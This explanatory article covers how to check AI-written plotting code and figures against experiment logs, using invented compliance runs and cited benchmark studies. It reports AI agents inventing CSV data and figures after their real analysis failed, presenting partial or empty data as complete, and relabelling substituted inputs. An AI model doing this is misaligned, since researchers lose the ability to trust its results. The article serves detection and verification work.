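# Checking AI-generated plots against the data they are meant to show

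## How a log becomes a plot, and where errors enter

Researchers who train and test AI models follow much of what happens through plots, such as curves of training loss, bars for benchmark scores, and lines showing how often a model obeys harmful requests. A program draws each plot from numbers recorded during an experiment. Until recently, the person who ran the experiment usually wrote that program. Now an AI coding assistant often writes it, or an agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files on its own) does everything from running the experiment to producing the finished figure. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task that each had given to an AI tool, and visualization was among the five most common tasks.

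AI-generated plotting code can run without an error message and still produce the wrong picture. The plot may show last week's results or swap the labels of two lines. Checking a plot means comparing it with the data behind it, which requires knowing how the code turns data into a plot.

### Two invented training runs

The following example and its numbers are invented. A team fine-tunes a language model in two separate runs, continuing its training each time on a smaller, chosen set of data. One run is the baseline, and the other adds a safety penalty, a term in the training objective that discourages harmful answers. A step is one update of the model's weights. At five points in training, the team sends both models the same harmful requests and records harmful compliance, the share of those requests that each model complies with.

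| Harmful compliance at step | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| With safety penalty | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

An accurate plot of these runs must show that the penalty run ends with lower compliance than the baseline (0.09 against 0.12) and that it spikes at step 800, where its compliance jumps from 0.18 to 0.38 while the baseline is at 0.15. The team hoped for the lower final value, but the spike should worry them because it takes the penalty run almost back to its starting value.

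Two simple calculations, both arithmetically correct, can each lose one of these facts. If the team leaves out step 800, the penalty run lies below the baseline at every remaining step. If the team averages all five steps instead, the penalty run has the worse average, 0.264 against the baseline's 0.244.

### From raw log to caption

The chain starts with the *raw log*, the file an experiment writes while it runs, before anyone filters, averages or renames anything. For the invented runs, it might hold one line per request, with the run's name, the step, the model's answer and a grader's verdict. Even the raw log can contain errors. For example, if a run crashes and restarts, the log might hold step 400 twice.

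A script then reads the raw logs and computes a *results file*, such as a CSV (a plain-text table) of ten averages. The script determines which runs count, how to handle answers that the grader could not parse, and whether to average over requests or over repeated trials. None of these choices can be seen in the ten averages.

The next step is the *plotting script*, the code that reads the data and draws the figure. It specifies which file to open and which columns to read, gives each *series* (one set of plotted values, such as one line) a label and a colour, and may also set the axis range or smooth the curve. Any of these can be wrong while the figure still looks tidy. *RealChart2Code* (2026) found that in most of proprietary models' failures at turning charts into code, the structure looks right but a series is on the wrong axis or has the wrong visual attribute.

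A plotting library builds the figure in memory as a *figure object* before drawing any pixels. In Matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library, a figure contains one or more plotting areas, which hold the lines, rectangles, text and legend, along with settings such as whether an axis is linear or logarithmic, according to its *Artist tutorial*. A renderer then draws the figure onto a canvas. A program checking the plot can read exact values from the figure object, instead of estimating them from the pixels of an image.

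Still, the image can differ from the figure object. The tutorial demonstrates this with a plotting area whose visible horizontal range runs from 0 to 1, to which it adds a rectangle that starts at 1. The library updates its record of where the data lie, but doesn't change the visible range until the user asks for rescaling. Until then, the figure object contains a rectangle that the image doesn't show.

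The *image* is what people share. A PNG pasted into a paper or slide is no longer linked to the script, so rerunning the experiment changes the log but not the picture. The *caption* comes last, and it can be wrong even when the picture is correct. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in business data, where an agent writes that it excluded trial accounts but the query it ran includes them. A plot would have the same problem if it were captioned "all checkpoints" but showed only four of them.

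### Why a clean run proves so little

Code stops with an error when it meets something it cannot execute, such as a missing file or a misspelt column name. It can still run on the wrong file if the column names are right. A clean run therefore rules out only the mistakes that stop the code, which would have been noticed anyway. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020) makes a similar point about charts. A crash or a visibly garbled picture misleads hardly anyone, because there is no credible message to believe, so the harm comes from charts that look fine.

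When data-analysis agents fail, they tend to deliver a wrong result that looks normal. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited DS-STAR, an agent that already verifies its own work in repeated rounds. Of 580 runs that scored zero on three benchmarks, 405 (69.8%) had delivered a normal-looking wrong result. Across the same benchmarks, the agent failed to deliver anything on only 84 tasks. The 69.8% is a share of failures, not of all runs, and the tasks were data analysis in general, so it is little help in estimating how often plots go wrong.

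Two of their examples apply directly here. In one, an agent had to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it merged them without a rule for pairing the entries and got a well-formed table of 25 rows. In the other, an inner join, which keeps only rows with a match in both tables, silently dropped a year of data. Suppose the script for the two invented runs joins their results by step, and the baseline's row for step 800 is missing because that evaluation finished late. The join also drops the penalty run's row for step 800, so the spike disappears and the penalty appears to help at every step in a smooth plot.

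### Faithful figures, and faithful figures of bad data

A figure is *faithful* when its marks, labels and scales agree with the intended source data and the figure or its caption states every transformation. *VisAudit* (Liu, Kahirov and colleagues, 2026) makes most of this definition testable by a program. It plants flaws in correct charts, such as a wrong title, swapped legend labels or an axis limit that cuts off a data point. It then asks an agent to repair each chart and compares the repaired chart's titles, axis labels, series, plotted values, legends and axis settings with those of the original. Two numbers x and y match when |x − y| ≤ 10⁻⁹ · max(1, |x|, |y|), which allows a difference of one billionth for a compliance rate between 0 and 1. If the planted flaw changed an axis range, the repaired range only has to cover the required data.

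Their benchmark supplies a source table and a written summary and guarantees that both are correct. A real plot comes with no such guarantee, which is why the definition needs the word "intended". A plot drawn accurately from the wrong results file matches its table but is still unfaithful to the experiment. The definition includes the clause about transformations because smoothing and averaging are legitimate as long as the reader can find out about them. A bar chart of the two five-step averages, labelled as such, would be faithful, but it would hide both of the facts that matter about the two runs. Faithfulness is therefore a minimum requirement, and a plot can meet it and still be the wrong choice.

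A plot can show its data accurately and still mislead if the data are bad. McNutt and colleagues divide the path to a chart into curating (collecting and combining data), wrangling (filtering and reshaping it), visualizing and reading, and errors can enter at every stage. In their example, two accurate plots of the same public dataset show opposite changes in world energy use in 2012. The total falls sharply because far fewer countries have records for that year, while the mean leaps because the remaining countries are OECD members, which use much more energy than the rest.

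Some errors in safety evaluations are worse. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) reviewed their own pipeline for testing safety benchmarks and listed the bugs that a reader could not have seen in the reported numbers. For CrowS-Pairs, a test of social bias built from pairs of sentences, their code marked the stereotypical sentence in each pair as the correct answer. The model Mistral-7B therefore scored 0.99, which looks like excellent fairness but meant an almost total preference for stereotypes. A bar at 0.99 would have plotted that score accurately. In another case, the code that extracted answers from the output of the model Qwen-2.5-7B could read only 44% of them and counted the other 56% as wrong.

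Comparing a figure with its log will expose any mismatch between them. But if the log is wrong and the figure reproduces it faithfully, the comparison will pass despite the error, which has to be fixed in the grader or the data collection.

### Reading a figure without having read the script

When researchers wrote their own plotting scripts, they did some checking in the process. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that a programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand must understand it first, or the change fails. Someone reviewing an AI-written change that has already passed automatic tests can approve it while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis adds that language models write code that looks plausible even when it is faulty, and that people tend to check automated work less than they should.

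Errors in a plot are often hard to notice because the person reading it may never open the script. Hand-written scripts also used to leave signs of haste in the plot, such as a default colour or a column name in the legend, which gave readers a reason to question it. An agent produces neat labels and matching fonts whether or not it read the right file.

Researchers' reports of their own checking are not very reassuring. Of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues collected, 52.8% mention running the code, 3% mention automated tests and 2% mention review by another person. Each account recalls a single episode from 2025, and some people will have left out checks they made. These limitations less easily explain why respondents' confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported. Their confidence was related instead to how much they trusted the tool and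 their own ability to do the task alone.

A careful reader probably can't make up for this by examining the finished product more closely. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two "AI scientist" systems, which go from an idea to a written paper without human help. A language model judged whether the research contained methodological flaws, such as choosing which results to report by their test scores. Given only the paper, the judge was right 51% of the time, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. This test involved neither plotting errors nor human readers, but a single figure contains less of the process than a whole paper does, so there is little reason to expect better results from figures.

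Readers often cannot get the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. With only the code, a reader can learn how a figure would be produced from a log but cannot check whether a published figure was produced from a particular log.

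### Why undetected errors matter more in safety research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not covertly pursuing its own goal. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model and use it for the next round of research.

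Their worry applies even if no agent sabotages the work. In most fields, they argue, people discover a mistake missed in one experiment through later research or when a real system goes wrong. In alignment research, an overly optimistic assessment can lead people to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the mistake, and the consequences could be catastrophic. They also expect the remaining mistakes to be hard to spot, because training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also often share weights and training data, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

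The team looks at the figure that lost step 800, concludes that the penalty helps throughout training, adopts it, and cites the figure in its next safety assessment. Nothing gives anyone a reason to recheck the script. If the bug had made the penalty look useless, someone would probably have checked the script because the result was disappointing. With habitual checking, people therefore find errors that make a favoured method look worse but miss those that make it look better. Running more experiments will not correct this bias if every round goes through the same script.

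A request for "a plot of compliance over training" doesn't specify which steps to include, what to do with unparsed answers or whether to smooth the curve, so the agent makes these choices in the code. Bowkis and colleagues list writing code for an experiment among "crisp" tasks, those with clear criteria for success, but this seems too generous for plotting code. They partly acknowledge the problem when they note that apparently crisp tasks contain many judgement calls, including how to present results.

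These errors are a reason for people in safety research to understand AI-written code, not just inspect its output. Understanding doesn't guarantee correct code, though. Li and colleagues introduced one of their seven bugs while fixing another, and caught it only because they looked at the scorer's raw output for each model and benchmark. The bigger difficulty is that agents can write code faster than any team can read it, so a rule that people must understand all of it would be impossible to follow. Plots are easier to check than most research code because, where the raw log survives, anyone with access can compare the figure with it without reading every line of code. But the log doesn't show what the team intended to plot. For a match between figure and log to mean much, someone still has to know which runs, steps and average the team wanted, and what the script actually does with them.

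## How often models draw plots wrongly, and which errors they make

Published error rates for AI-drawn plots range from about 6% to 80%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the task and in what researchers counted as an error. Models do well when given a small finished table, but much worse when they have to select and combine the data themselves, as with experiment logs, or copy a chart from a picture.

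### Plotting a table that someone has already prepared

In the simplest tests, a model gets a written description of a chart and its data, and writes the plotting code. Ford and Rios (2025) ran such a test with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in *Does It Run and Is That Enough?*. When a script crashed, their system sent the error message back to the model, which had up to three attempts to fix the script. On 1,423 descriptions, this cut the share of scripts that failed to run from 14.1% to 4.5%.

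They then checked 100 randomly chosen finished charts by hand and judged 83 fully successful. Another 11 had the wrong style, such as a line chart in place of bars, and 6 had wrong values, misaligned axes or other structural faults. The repair loop responds only to crashes, so it could not have caught those six. With only 100 charts checked, six structural faults are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%. Since language models had generated the descriptions and data, the test probably contained few of the gaps and duplicates found in real logs.

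### Selecting and combining real data

*Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's o1, on 25 requests based on tables from Statistics Netherlands. Each model saw the column names, a description and one sample row, and had a single attempt. The researchers answered 22 yes-or-no questions about each result. The models averaged 8.3 out of 10 for code, 6.5 for visual design and about 6 for handling the data.

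One request was for a plot of the number of newborn boys and girls in each region of the Caribbean Netherlands. The researchers show four models' answers. All four scripts ran, but two models grouped the births by year instead of by region, and a third averaged all the regions into a single result. Only o1 drew the requested plot.

Three other errors came up repeatedly:

- Some scripts contained *hard-coded* values, meaning numbers typed into the code instead of read from the table. Such a plot stays the same when the data change.
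- Some scripts skipped an aggregation. If a table has several rows for each period and the script neither averages nor separates them, the plot fills with overlapping lines.
- Some axes were out of order because the table held its dates as text, which a plotting library doesn't recognise as dates.

A badly sorted axis can reverse a plot's apparent result even when every plotted value is correct. Suppose the script for the two invented runs reads the step numbers as text and sorts them alphabetically, in the order 100, 1600, 200, 400, 800. The penalty run's line now ends at 0.38 and the baseline's at 0.15, so the penalty seems to leave the model far more compliant with harmful requests.

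The low data scores may be partly due to the separate search program that chose the table for each request. Its first choice was the intended table for only 36% of the questions, although most of its other first choices held similar data. Suleymanli and colleagues also let Claude 3.7 run its code, look at the plot and revise it, and it got a very good data score of 9.43. They didn't test Claude 3.7 without this process, so some of the improvement over the other models may come from using a newer model.

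*DEEPCHART* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test. Its 1,482 tasks draw on scientific papers, company filings and market reports, and the model has to find the relevant numbers, calculate new ones from them and then draw the chart. The researchers score each stage separately. They score the numbers with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which equals 1 for a perfect answer. P is the share of the model's numbers that match the reference, and R is the share of the reference numbers that the model found.

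On the tasks from scientific papers, eight models averaged 0.69 for the numbers they extracted but only 0.24 for the numbers they calculated. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the strongest models in the test, scored 0.79 and 0.23. When the researchers added the paper's full text around the data, the averages fell to 0.60 and 0.21. The models therefore lose most accuracy in the calculations between finding the right numbers and plotting them, such as averaging, normalising and taking ratios.

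These scores could be too low or too high for research plots. The models had to state their calculated numbers in the answer, and an agent that computes an average by running code would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But the scoring ignores labels when it matches numbers, so a model that swapped the values of the baseline and the penalty run would still get full marks for its data.

*Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026) also places most errors before the drawing stage. It attributed 32.4% of models' mistakes on real-world tables to filtering, typically because the model missed a condition that the question implied but didn't state. Another 23.2% were mistakes in transforming the data. Only 6.8% were visualization errors, usually a wrong axis range. These are shares of all errors, so they don't give the chance that a particular plot is wrong. They suggest that comparing a plot with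 its results file would miss many mistakes, because filtering happens before that file is written.

### Copying and editing existing charts

Many benchmarks give a model a picture of a chart and ask for code that reproduces it. *RealChart2Code* tested 14 models on 2,896 tasks of this general kind. In 1,016 of them the model saw only the picture, and in another 1,016 it also received the raw data files. In the other 864, it had to correct errors that the researchers had put into a chart.

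Open-weight models failed mostly on execution and layout. They called functions and libraries that don't exist, and when their code ran, it often produced overlapping panels. About a fifth of the scripts from one of them, Qwen3-VL-235B, specified a plotting style that no library has. Proprietary models mostly made the data-mapping errors described earlier, such as putting a series on the wrong axis. Better coding ability therefore leads to fewer crashes but more wrong plots that look normal.

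*RealChart2Code* describes syntax errors in proprietary models as minimal, but GPT-5.1's scripts failed to run in 35% of the tasks with raw data. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which had the best overall result, earned only about half of the available points for visual accuracy, with crashed scripts scored as zero.

Another frequent problem in the correction tasks was *regressive editing*, in which the model makes the requested change but breaks something that was previously right. Suppose the team with the two invented runs asks an agent to move the legend away from the curves. The agent rewrites the plotting function and moves the legend, but also swaps the two labels. The team checks only the legend's position and accepts the plot. To catch such errors, people need to check the whole figure after any edit.

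*RealChart2Code* gives no rate for regressive editing. Its correction tasks also differ from ordinary editing, because the model received only a picture and an instruction, and was prompted to generate synthetic data resembling the original. An agent with the real script could often change a single line and leave the data alone, which should make regressive editing less common.

*CHARTJUDGEBENCH* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies how well models judge charts, but it also contains the most detailed count of errors in this area. In a random sample of 200 first attempts by GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Seed1.6-VL at copying or editing charts, 27 were correct, 14 produced no image, and 159 had at least one flaw.

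| Flaw | What it looks like | Charts with it (of 159) |
|---|---|---|
| Data encoding | A series is missing or mismatched but still has a legend entry | 69 |
| Text occlusion | Labels overlap and become hard to read | 62 |
| Component positioning | A legend or panel covers the data | 57 |
| Colour | Series are hard to tell apart | 54 |
| Visual style | Lines or markers have unsuitable sizes or fills | 43 |
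| Axis scaling | The axis limit cuts off the highest values | 36 |
| Aspect ratio | The figure looks stretched or squashed | 19 |
| Other | | 15 |

The counts add up to more than 159 because 122 of the charts had two or more kinds of flaw. Many of these flaws only make a chart ugly or hard to read. Those that change what a reader would conclude are mainly flaws in data encoding and axis scaling. Between 69 and 105 of the 200 outputs (35% to 53%) had at least one of those two, depending on how often they occurred together.

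The 35% rate is far above the 6% that Ford and Rios found with a much weaker model. The most likely reason is that a model copying a chart has to estimate the data from a picture. Wu and colleagues trace both kinds of error to this, since the model misreads the values and then sets an axis limit too low for the real ones. A script that reads the data from a results file doesn't have to estimate it, so 35% is probably too high for everyday plotting. The catalogue of errors is more useful as a list of things to look for. For example, a hard-coded axis limit can cut off the highest point in any script's plot if someone chose the limit before the latest results arrived.

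### Writing plotting code and painting an image

In all the tests so far, the models write code and a plotting library calculates where each mark goes. If the code and the data are right, a compliance rate of 0.38 is plotted at 0.38. An image model instead generates the pixels directly. No separate program converts the numbers into positions, so a bar can be slightly too tall even when the data and instructions in the prompt are correct.

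In *PAPERBANANA*, Zhu, Meng and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of drawing plots within one system for making academic figures: Gemini 3 Pro wrote Matplotlib code, and Nano-Banana-Pro, Google's image model, painted the plots directly. Each of the 240 test cases had a data table and a short description, and a model compared the results with human-made plots. The painted plots scored higher for readability and looks but lower for faithfulness to the data. The researchers also inspected the plots themselves and found that the image model drew sparse plots faithfully but produced wrong numbers or repeated elements in dense ones. They don't report how many values were wrong under either method, so the comparison shows which method is more accurate but not by how much.

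*Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026) found that Nano-Banana-Pro, when asked to draw y = x ln x, produced a plausible curve with the wrong intercepts and extrema. The true curve crosses zero at x = 1 and reaches its minimum near x = 0.37. A few lines of code would plot both points correctly.

Zhu and colleagues suggest painting sparse plots and using code for dense ones. For research results, painting seems the worse choice even for sparse plots, because a painted plot has no plotting script or figure object to check, and the only gain is a nicer-looking picture. Code is already the usual method in AI research systems, according to Ding and colleagues. They also describe a benchmark on which strong image-editing models failed on scientific figures because they ignored the data behind the picture. Standard measures of image similarity did not show whether an edit was correct.

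### Real logs and newer models

None of these tests measures how often an agent draws a plot wrongly when it works from a research project's logs. Most use small, clean tables or start from an existing chart that shows the right answer. Such logs may contain restarted runs, late evaluations and several files with nearly the same name, and the user may not specify which to use.

*DV-World* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to those conditions. In some of its 260 tasks, a model had to adapt an existing chart to a new dataset, which had about 52,600 rows on average. The best score on these was 51 out of 100. In other tasks, the request was ambiguous in about three ways and the model could ask a simulated user questions. The best score on those was 40. The scores cover design as well as accuracy, and for the ambiguous requests they also cover how well the model handled the conversation,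 so a score of 40 doesn't mean that 60% of the charts were wrong.

In practice, the error rate could be higher than in the benchmarks, because logs are messier, or lower, because agents can inspect the data and try again. *Beyond Static Charts* (September 2026) tested models on interactive charts. The models' code ran in at least 99% of cases, but the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, fully passed only 41.5% of the tasks. Claude 4.5 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro all date from late 2025, so the plotting results above probably overstate the error rates of the newest models.

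*A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (November 2026) tested newer models on a related task, writing database queries, which do the same selecting and averaging that precedes many plots. Only 2.6% of Claude 5's queries and 1.0% of GPT 6's had syntax errors. Among the queries without syntax errors, 8.6% and 4.6% aggregated the data wrongly. The models also left out a dimension, a category by which the data should be split, in 19.0% and 17.7% of their queries. If a query for the two invented runs left out the run's name, it could average the baseline and the penalty run into a single smooth line.

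## Plots drawn from old, partial or invented data

Suppose the team with the two invented runs trained the penalty model twice. The first attempt used too weak a penalty, and its harmful compliance ended at 0.14. The second attempt, which the team wants to plot, ended at 0.09. Both results files are in the same folder. If the plotting script reads the older file, the penalty run ends above the baseline's 0.12, and the penalty appears to make the model slightly worse. Every point on the line matches the file, and the file accurately records a real run, but not the one the team meant to plot.

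### Old files that look current

A *stale file* is a results file or image left over from an earlier run that someone uses as if it were current. One way to pick up a stale file is through a filename pattern:

```python
files = sorted(glob.glob("results/penalty_run*.csv"))
penalty = pd.read_csv(files[-1])  # latest run
```

The asterisk matches any text, so the list contains every penalty run in the folder, and `files[-1]` takes the last one. Suppose the weak-penalty run is `penalty_run9.csv` and the new one is `penalty_run10.csv`. Python sorts the names alphabetically and puts 10 before 9, so the script reads run 9. The same code picked the latest file correctly for the first nine runs, which makes the bug easy to miss. If the script averaged the two files instead, its plot would end at 0.115, and the penalty would seem to make almost no difference.

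Caches, which store earlier results for a program to reuse and so save time, cause similar errors. The program files each result under a key, and if the key leaves out something important, a later request can get the wrong result. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe 28 incidents from four AI systems they built for Earth science. In one, the cache key contained the variable, the years and the region but not the months. A request for the whole year therefore retrieved a file covering only June to August, which became the observational baseline for a comparison of several climate models. The message announcing the reuse didn't mention months, so nothing the agent read could have revealed the error. In another incident, the key rounded a region's coordinates to one decimal place, so two neighbouring regions shared a file.

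The team could make the same mistake if they cached grades by run and step but not by grader version. After they fixed a bug in the grader, their plot would still show the old grades.

Someone who reads the code in a notebook can still miss that a plot shows old data. A notebook is a document made of code blocks, called cells, which the user can run in any order while the variables stay in memory. If someone changes the filename in the loading cell from run 9 to run 10 but reruns only the plotting cell, the notebook shows the right filename above a plot of the old data. Restarting the notebook and running every cell from the top clears the leftover variables.

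Image files can also be out of date. If a script crashes before it saves its figure, the `compliance.png` from an earlier run stays in the folder, and the paper still includes it. The crash produces an error message, but it may be buried in the output of a long series of commands that kept running after the crash.

### Files with missing data

A script can also read the right file too early, while the evaluation is still writing to it. If the rows for the last steps are missing, the line stops short and someone may notice. But if the grader has finished only 100 of the 500 requests at step 800, the script averages those 100 and plots a point that looks like any other.

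AI agents are bad at noticing such gaps. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on multi-step tasks, 2,100 runs in all, and deliberately made one of the agents' tools fail. When the tool refused access, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 13–15% of runs. When it returned an incomplete or degraded result without an error, they did so in 38.3%. One agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000 dollars, which was the sum of half the rows; the correct total was 48,750 dollars.

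The likely reason is that an incomplete table can still look like usable data, while a refusal is hard to mistake for data. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once. These error rates were measured after planted faults, so they don't show how often agents meet incomplete files in practice. Two of the four agents used older Llama models, but even DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated least overall, did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

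Caching can make a temporary gap in the data permanent. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe another incident, in which a retrieval tool checked only the start date of a request. When a request ended in the future, the tool returned the data that existed so far, reported full coverage and cached the incomplete file under the full date range.

### Invented data

Hard-coded values, like those that Suleymanli and colleagues found, can be correct at first. An agent that has just printed the ten averages may copy them into the script, and the plot is correct until the next run produces new averages.

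An error handler can do more damage because it may supply numbers that no experiment produced. The following script tries to read the penalty run and generates a substitute if anything goes wrong:

```python
try:
    penalty = pd.read_csv("results/penalty_run10.csv")
except Exception:
    step = np.array([100, 200, 400, 800, 1600])
    rate = 0.42 * np.exp(-step / 1000)
    rate = rate + np.random.normal(0, 0.01, 5)
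    penalty = pd.DataFrame({"step": step, "rate": rate})
```

An agent might write this fallback to test the plotting code before the results exist. The fallback then stays in the script and runs whenever someone moves or renames the data file. Its curve falls smoothly from 0.38 to 0.085, apart from a little random noise. The last value is close to the real 0.09, so someone who only glanced at the end of the line probably wouldn't suspect anything. But at step 800 the curve is at about 0.19, while the real run spiked to 0.38.

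Agents have done this in research tasks. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the computational results of 30 physics papers, given only the paper and instructions. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following instructions but only 21% for the accuracy of its data. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so these scores are probably out of date, but the agents' failures are still instructive.

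In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of finding the cause, the agent fabricated CSV files using a simplified formula, typed-in values or curves fitted by hand. The files had the required format, so the fabrication was hard to detect from them alone.

One task involved the density matrix renormalization group, a method for calculating the properties of quantum systems with many interacting parts. The agent wrote most of the code, but the stage that should have refined the answer only repeated the warm-up. The figure scripts then bypassed the simulation and drew exponential decay curves with preset decay constants. Values in several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. Comparing the figures with the agent's CSV files would probably not have exposed the problem, because both came from the same invented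 curves.

The instructions had prohibited hard-coded outputs. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift from their instructions during long tasks. Users therefore still need to check for invented data, even when they have told the agent not to invent any.

They don't report how many runs contained fabricated data, but a larger study of research agents does. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 research tasks to eight combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. An AI judge examined the code, logs, data and report from each of the 800 runs and found fabricated metrics, data tables or charts in 125 (15.6%). The rate was 3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 but 36% for Qwen3.7-Max.

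The judge mostly agreed with human experts on a sample of 50 runs, but Fei and colleagues don't give its accuracy for each type of failure. A gap as large as the one between 3% and 36% is probably real, but smaller differences between models may not be. The tasks covered whole research projects, often without a dataset to start from, so an agent that only has to plot an existing file should have less need to invent data.

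One example from Fei and colleagues is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of several studies. One source gave its numbers in images that the agent's web tool couldn't read, and the tool replied that it couldn't estimate them. The agent then assumed a weight gain for the control group and filled in the other groups' averages from fragments of the text. It used these inputs to calculate effect sizes with confidence intervals, including one result with p = 0.047. A plot of those intervals would look like precise evidence. Fei and colleagues call the case borderline because some of the inputs were real and the agent described the step as a "reconstruction".

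In 69% of the study's runs, the agent tested a model on its own synthetic outputs or relied on some other shortcut. Not all of these runs had faked results, because some of the agents openly stated that their data were simulated. A plot labelled as a simulation can be faithful, even if readers can learn little about the world from it.

In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) looked for invented data in computational biology. They gave 13 models 20 tasks based on published studies and had an AI judge tag the failures in each of the 260 runs. One tag, "synthetic or placeholder output", covers dummy, empty or formula-generated values that the agent wrote instead of deriving results from the real data. Another, "incomplete data", covers analyses of fewer samples or conditions than the task specified. Both tags were more common in the lowest-scoring runs than in runs overall.

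In *PRBench*, agents invented data after the real analysis had failed. A neat plot therefore deserves more suspicion if the log of the run that produced it contains crashes, timeouts or failed downloads.

### Tracing each line to a file

Fei and colleagues conclude that the evidence that would have exposed most failures was already in the agent's run folder, but the agent never compared it with the report. Many errors in plots should be equally easy to expose. A checker can trace each series back through the script and record the file its values came from. If the script selects files by a filename pattern, the path isn't known until the script runs, so the script should print the full path of every file it opens. In the team's case, it would print `penalty_run9.csv`. If the values don't come from a file, someone typed them in or the script generated them.

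Tracing a plot back to its data requires following the code that actually ran. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, the submitted script contained a genuine search for the best solution to a problem in quantum error correction, but by default it returned a stored answer. The search ran only if someone changed a setting. A reader who found the search function might easily have assumed it had produced the result.

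A quick test is to rename the results file and run the plotting script again. The script should crash. If it still plots values, they are coming from a cache, a fallback or the script itself.

A file at the correct path may still hold the wrong data. Another run may have overwritten it, or an agent may have filled it with invented values. In the incident with the two neighbouring regions, every report named the region the user had requested, although the shared file held data for the other one.

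### Modification times and hashes

Computers record when each file last changed. Normally, the raw log is older than the results file, which is older than the image. If the raw log is newer than the results file, the averages may leave out recent data. If the image is older than the results file, the plotting script has not saved a new figure since the results changed.

A recent modification time is weak evidence that a file's data are new, because copying an old file or downloading a project with the version-control program Git can update it. A script that reads old values from a cache and writes them to a new CSV also produces a file with today's date. The check can also raise false alarms, for example when someone adds a harmless comment to a log after the analysis.

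A *hash* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Two identical files have the same hash whatever their names and dates, and changing one character almost certainly changes it. The team can record the hash of the penalty run's results file when the evaluation finishes, and have the plotting script calculate the hash of the file it reads. If the hashes differ, the script is reading different data. This check catches an old file copied under a new name, which modification times would miss.

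Hashes can also reveal accidental duplicates. If the baseline and penalty files have the same hash, someone has probably saved the same run under both names.

Comparing hashes works only if somebody recorded the hash of the right file. If the hash was taken from a fabricated CSV, that CSV will match it every time. A mismatch doesn't always mean the data changed, since sorting the rows differently also changes the hash. Image hashes are even less useful, because some formats store the creation date in the file, so two plots that look identical can have different hashes.

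### Run identifiers and row counts

A run identifier is a unique name that the training program gives to each run. If every row of the log and results file includes it, the plotting script can compare it with the identifier of the requested run and stop if they differ. This is safer than using filenames, which people change.

Identifiers, such as exact model names, can reveal substitutions that a written summary hides. In one case from Kuznetsov and colleagues, a user's study used ten climate models, including three chosen for their high resolution. A later session replaced those three with standard-resolution versions and presented the result as "the ten selected models". Comparing the two lists of model names would have revealed the change. But an identifier doesn't show whether the data are complete, and a script that reads the identifier from a settings file instead of the log can attach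 the right name to the wrong rows.

Row counts help to find missing data. If the team sends 500 requests to each model at five steps, each run's raw log should contain 2,500 graded answers. It's better to count the rows for each step than to rely on the total, because duplicate rows can hide missing ones. If a restarted run logged step 400 twice and the results for step 800 are missing, the total is still 2,500.

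The person checking should count the rows with a command instead of accepting the agent's count. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which a CSV file contained column headings but no data. Claude reported loading 2,400 rows and gave averages for vibration and temperature. In all three scenarios with an empty source file, every model tested generated synthetic data and delivered a report based on it.

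The expected count also has to come from a source other than the data the agent received. Kaynar and colleagues reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs by adding code that checked the agent's answers and a second model that monitored the agent. One check recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved, so if the tool had returned only half the table, a correct sum of that half would probably have passed.

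Row counts offer no protection against well-formed invented data. The fallback in the team's script produces exactly five values, one for each step.

### Searching the script for invented values

Hard-coded and synthetic values often leave searchable traces in the code, such as long lists of numbers, random-number generators, `except` blocks that assign data, and words like "synthetic", "dummy", "placeholder" and "fallback". Comments can also reveal such values. In the meta-analysis, the agent wrote in its comments that it was reconstructing averages and assuming a baseline.

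Kuznetsov and colleagues automated part of this search after they caught agents filling variables named like climate-model output with random numbers when a download had failed. Their checker now blocks any script with that pattern, and has already blocked some in practice. They also banned synthetic fallbacks altogether, so a tool that can't reach its data must report a failure and name what is missing. In a plotting script, the simplest equivalent is to delete the error handler and let the script crash.

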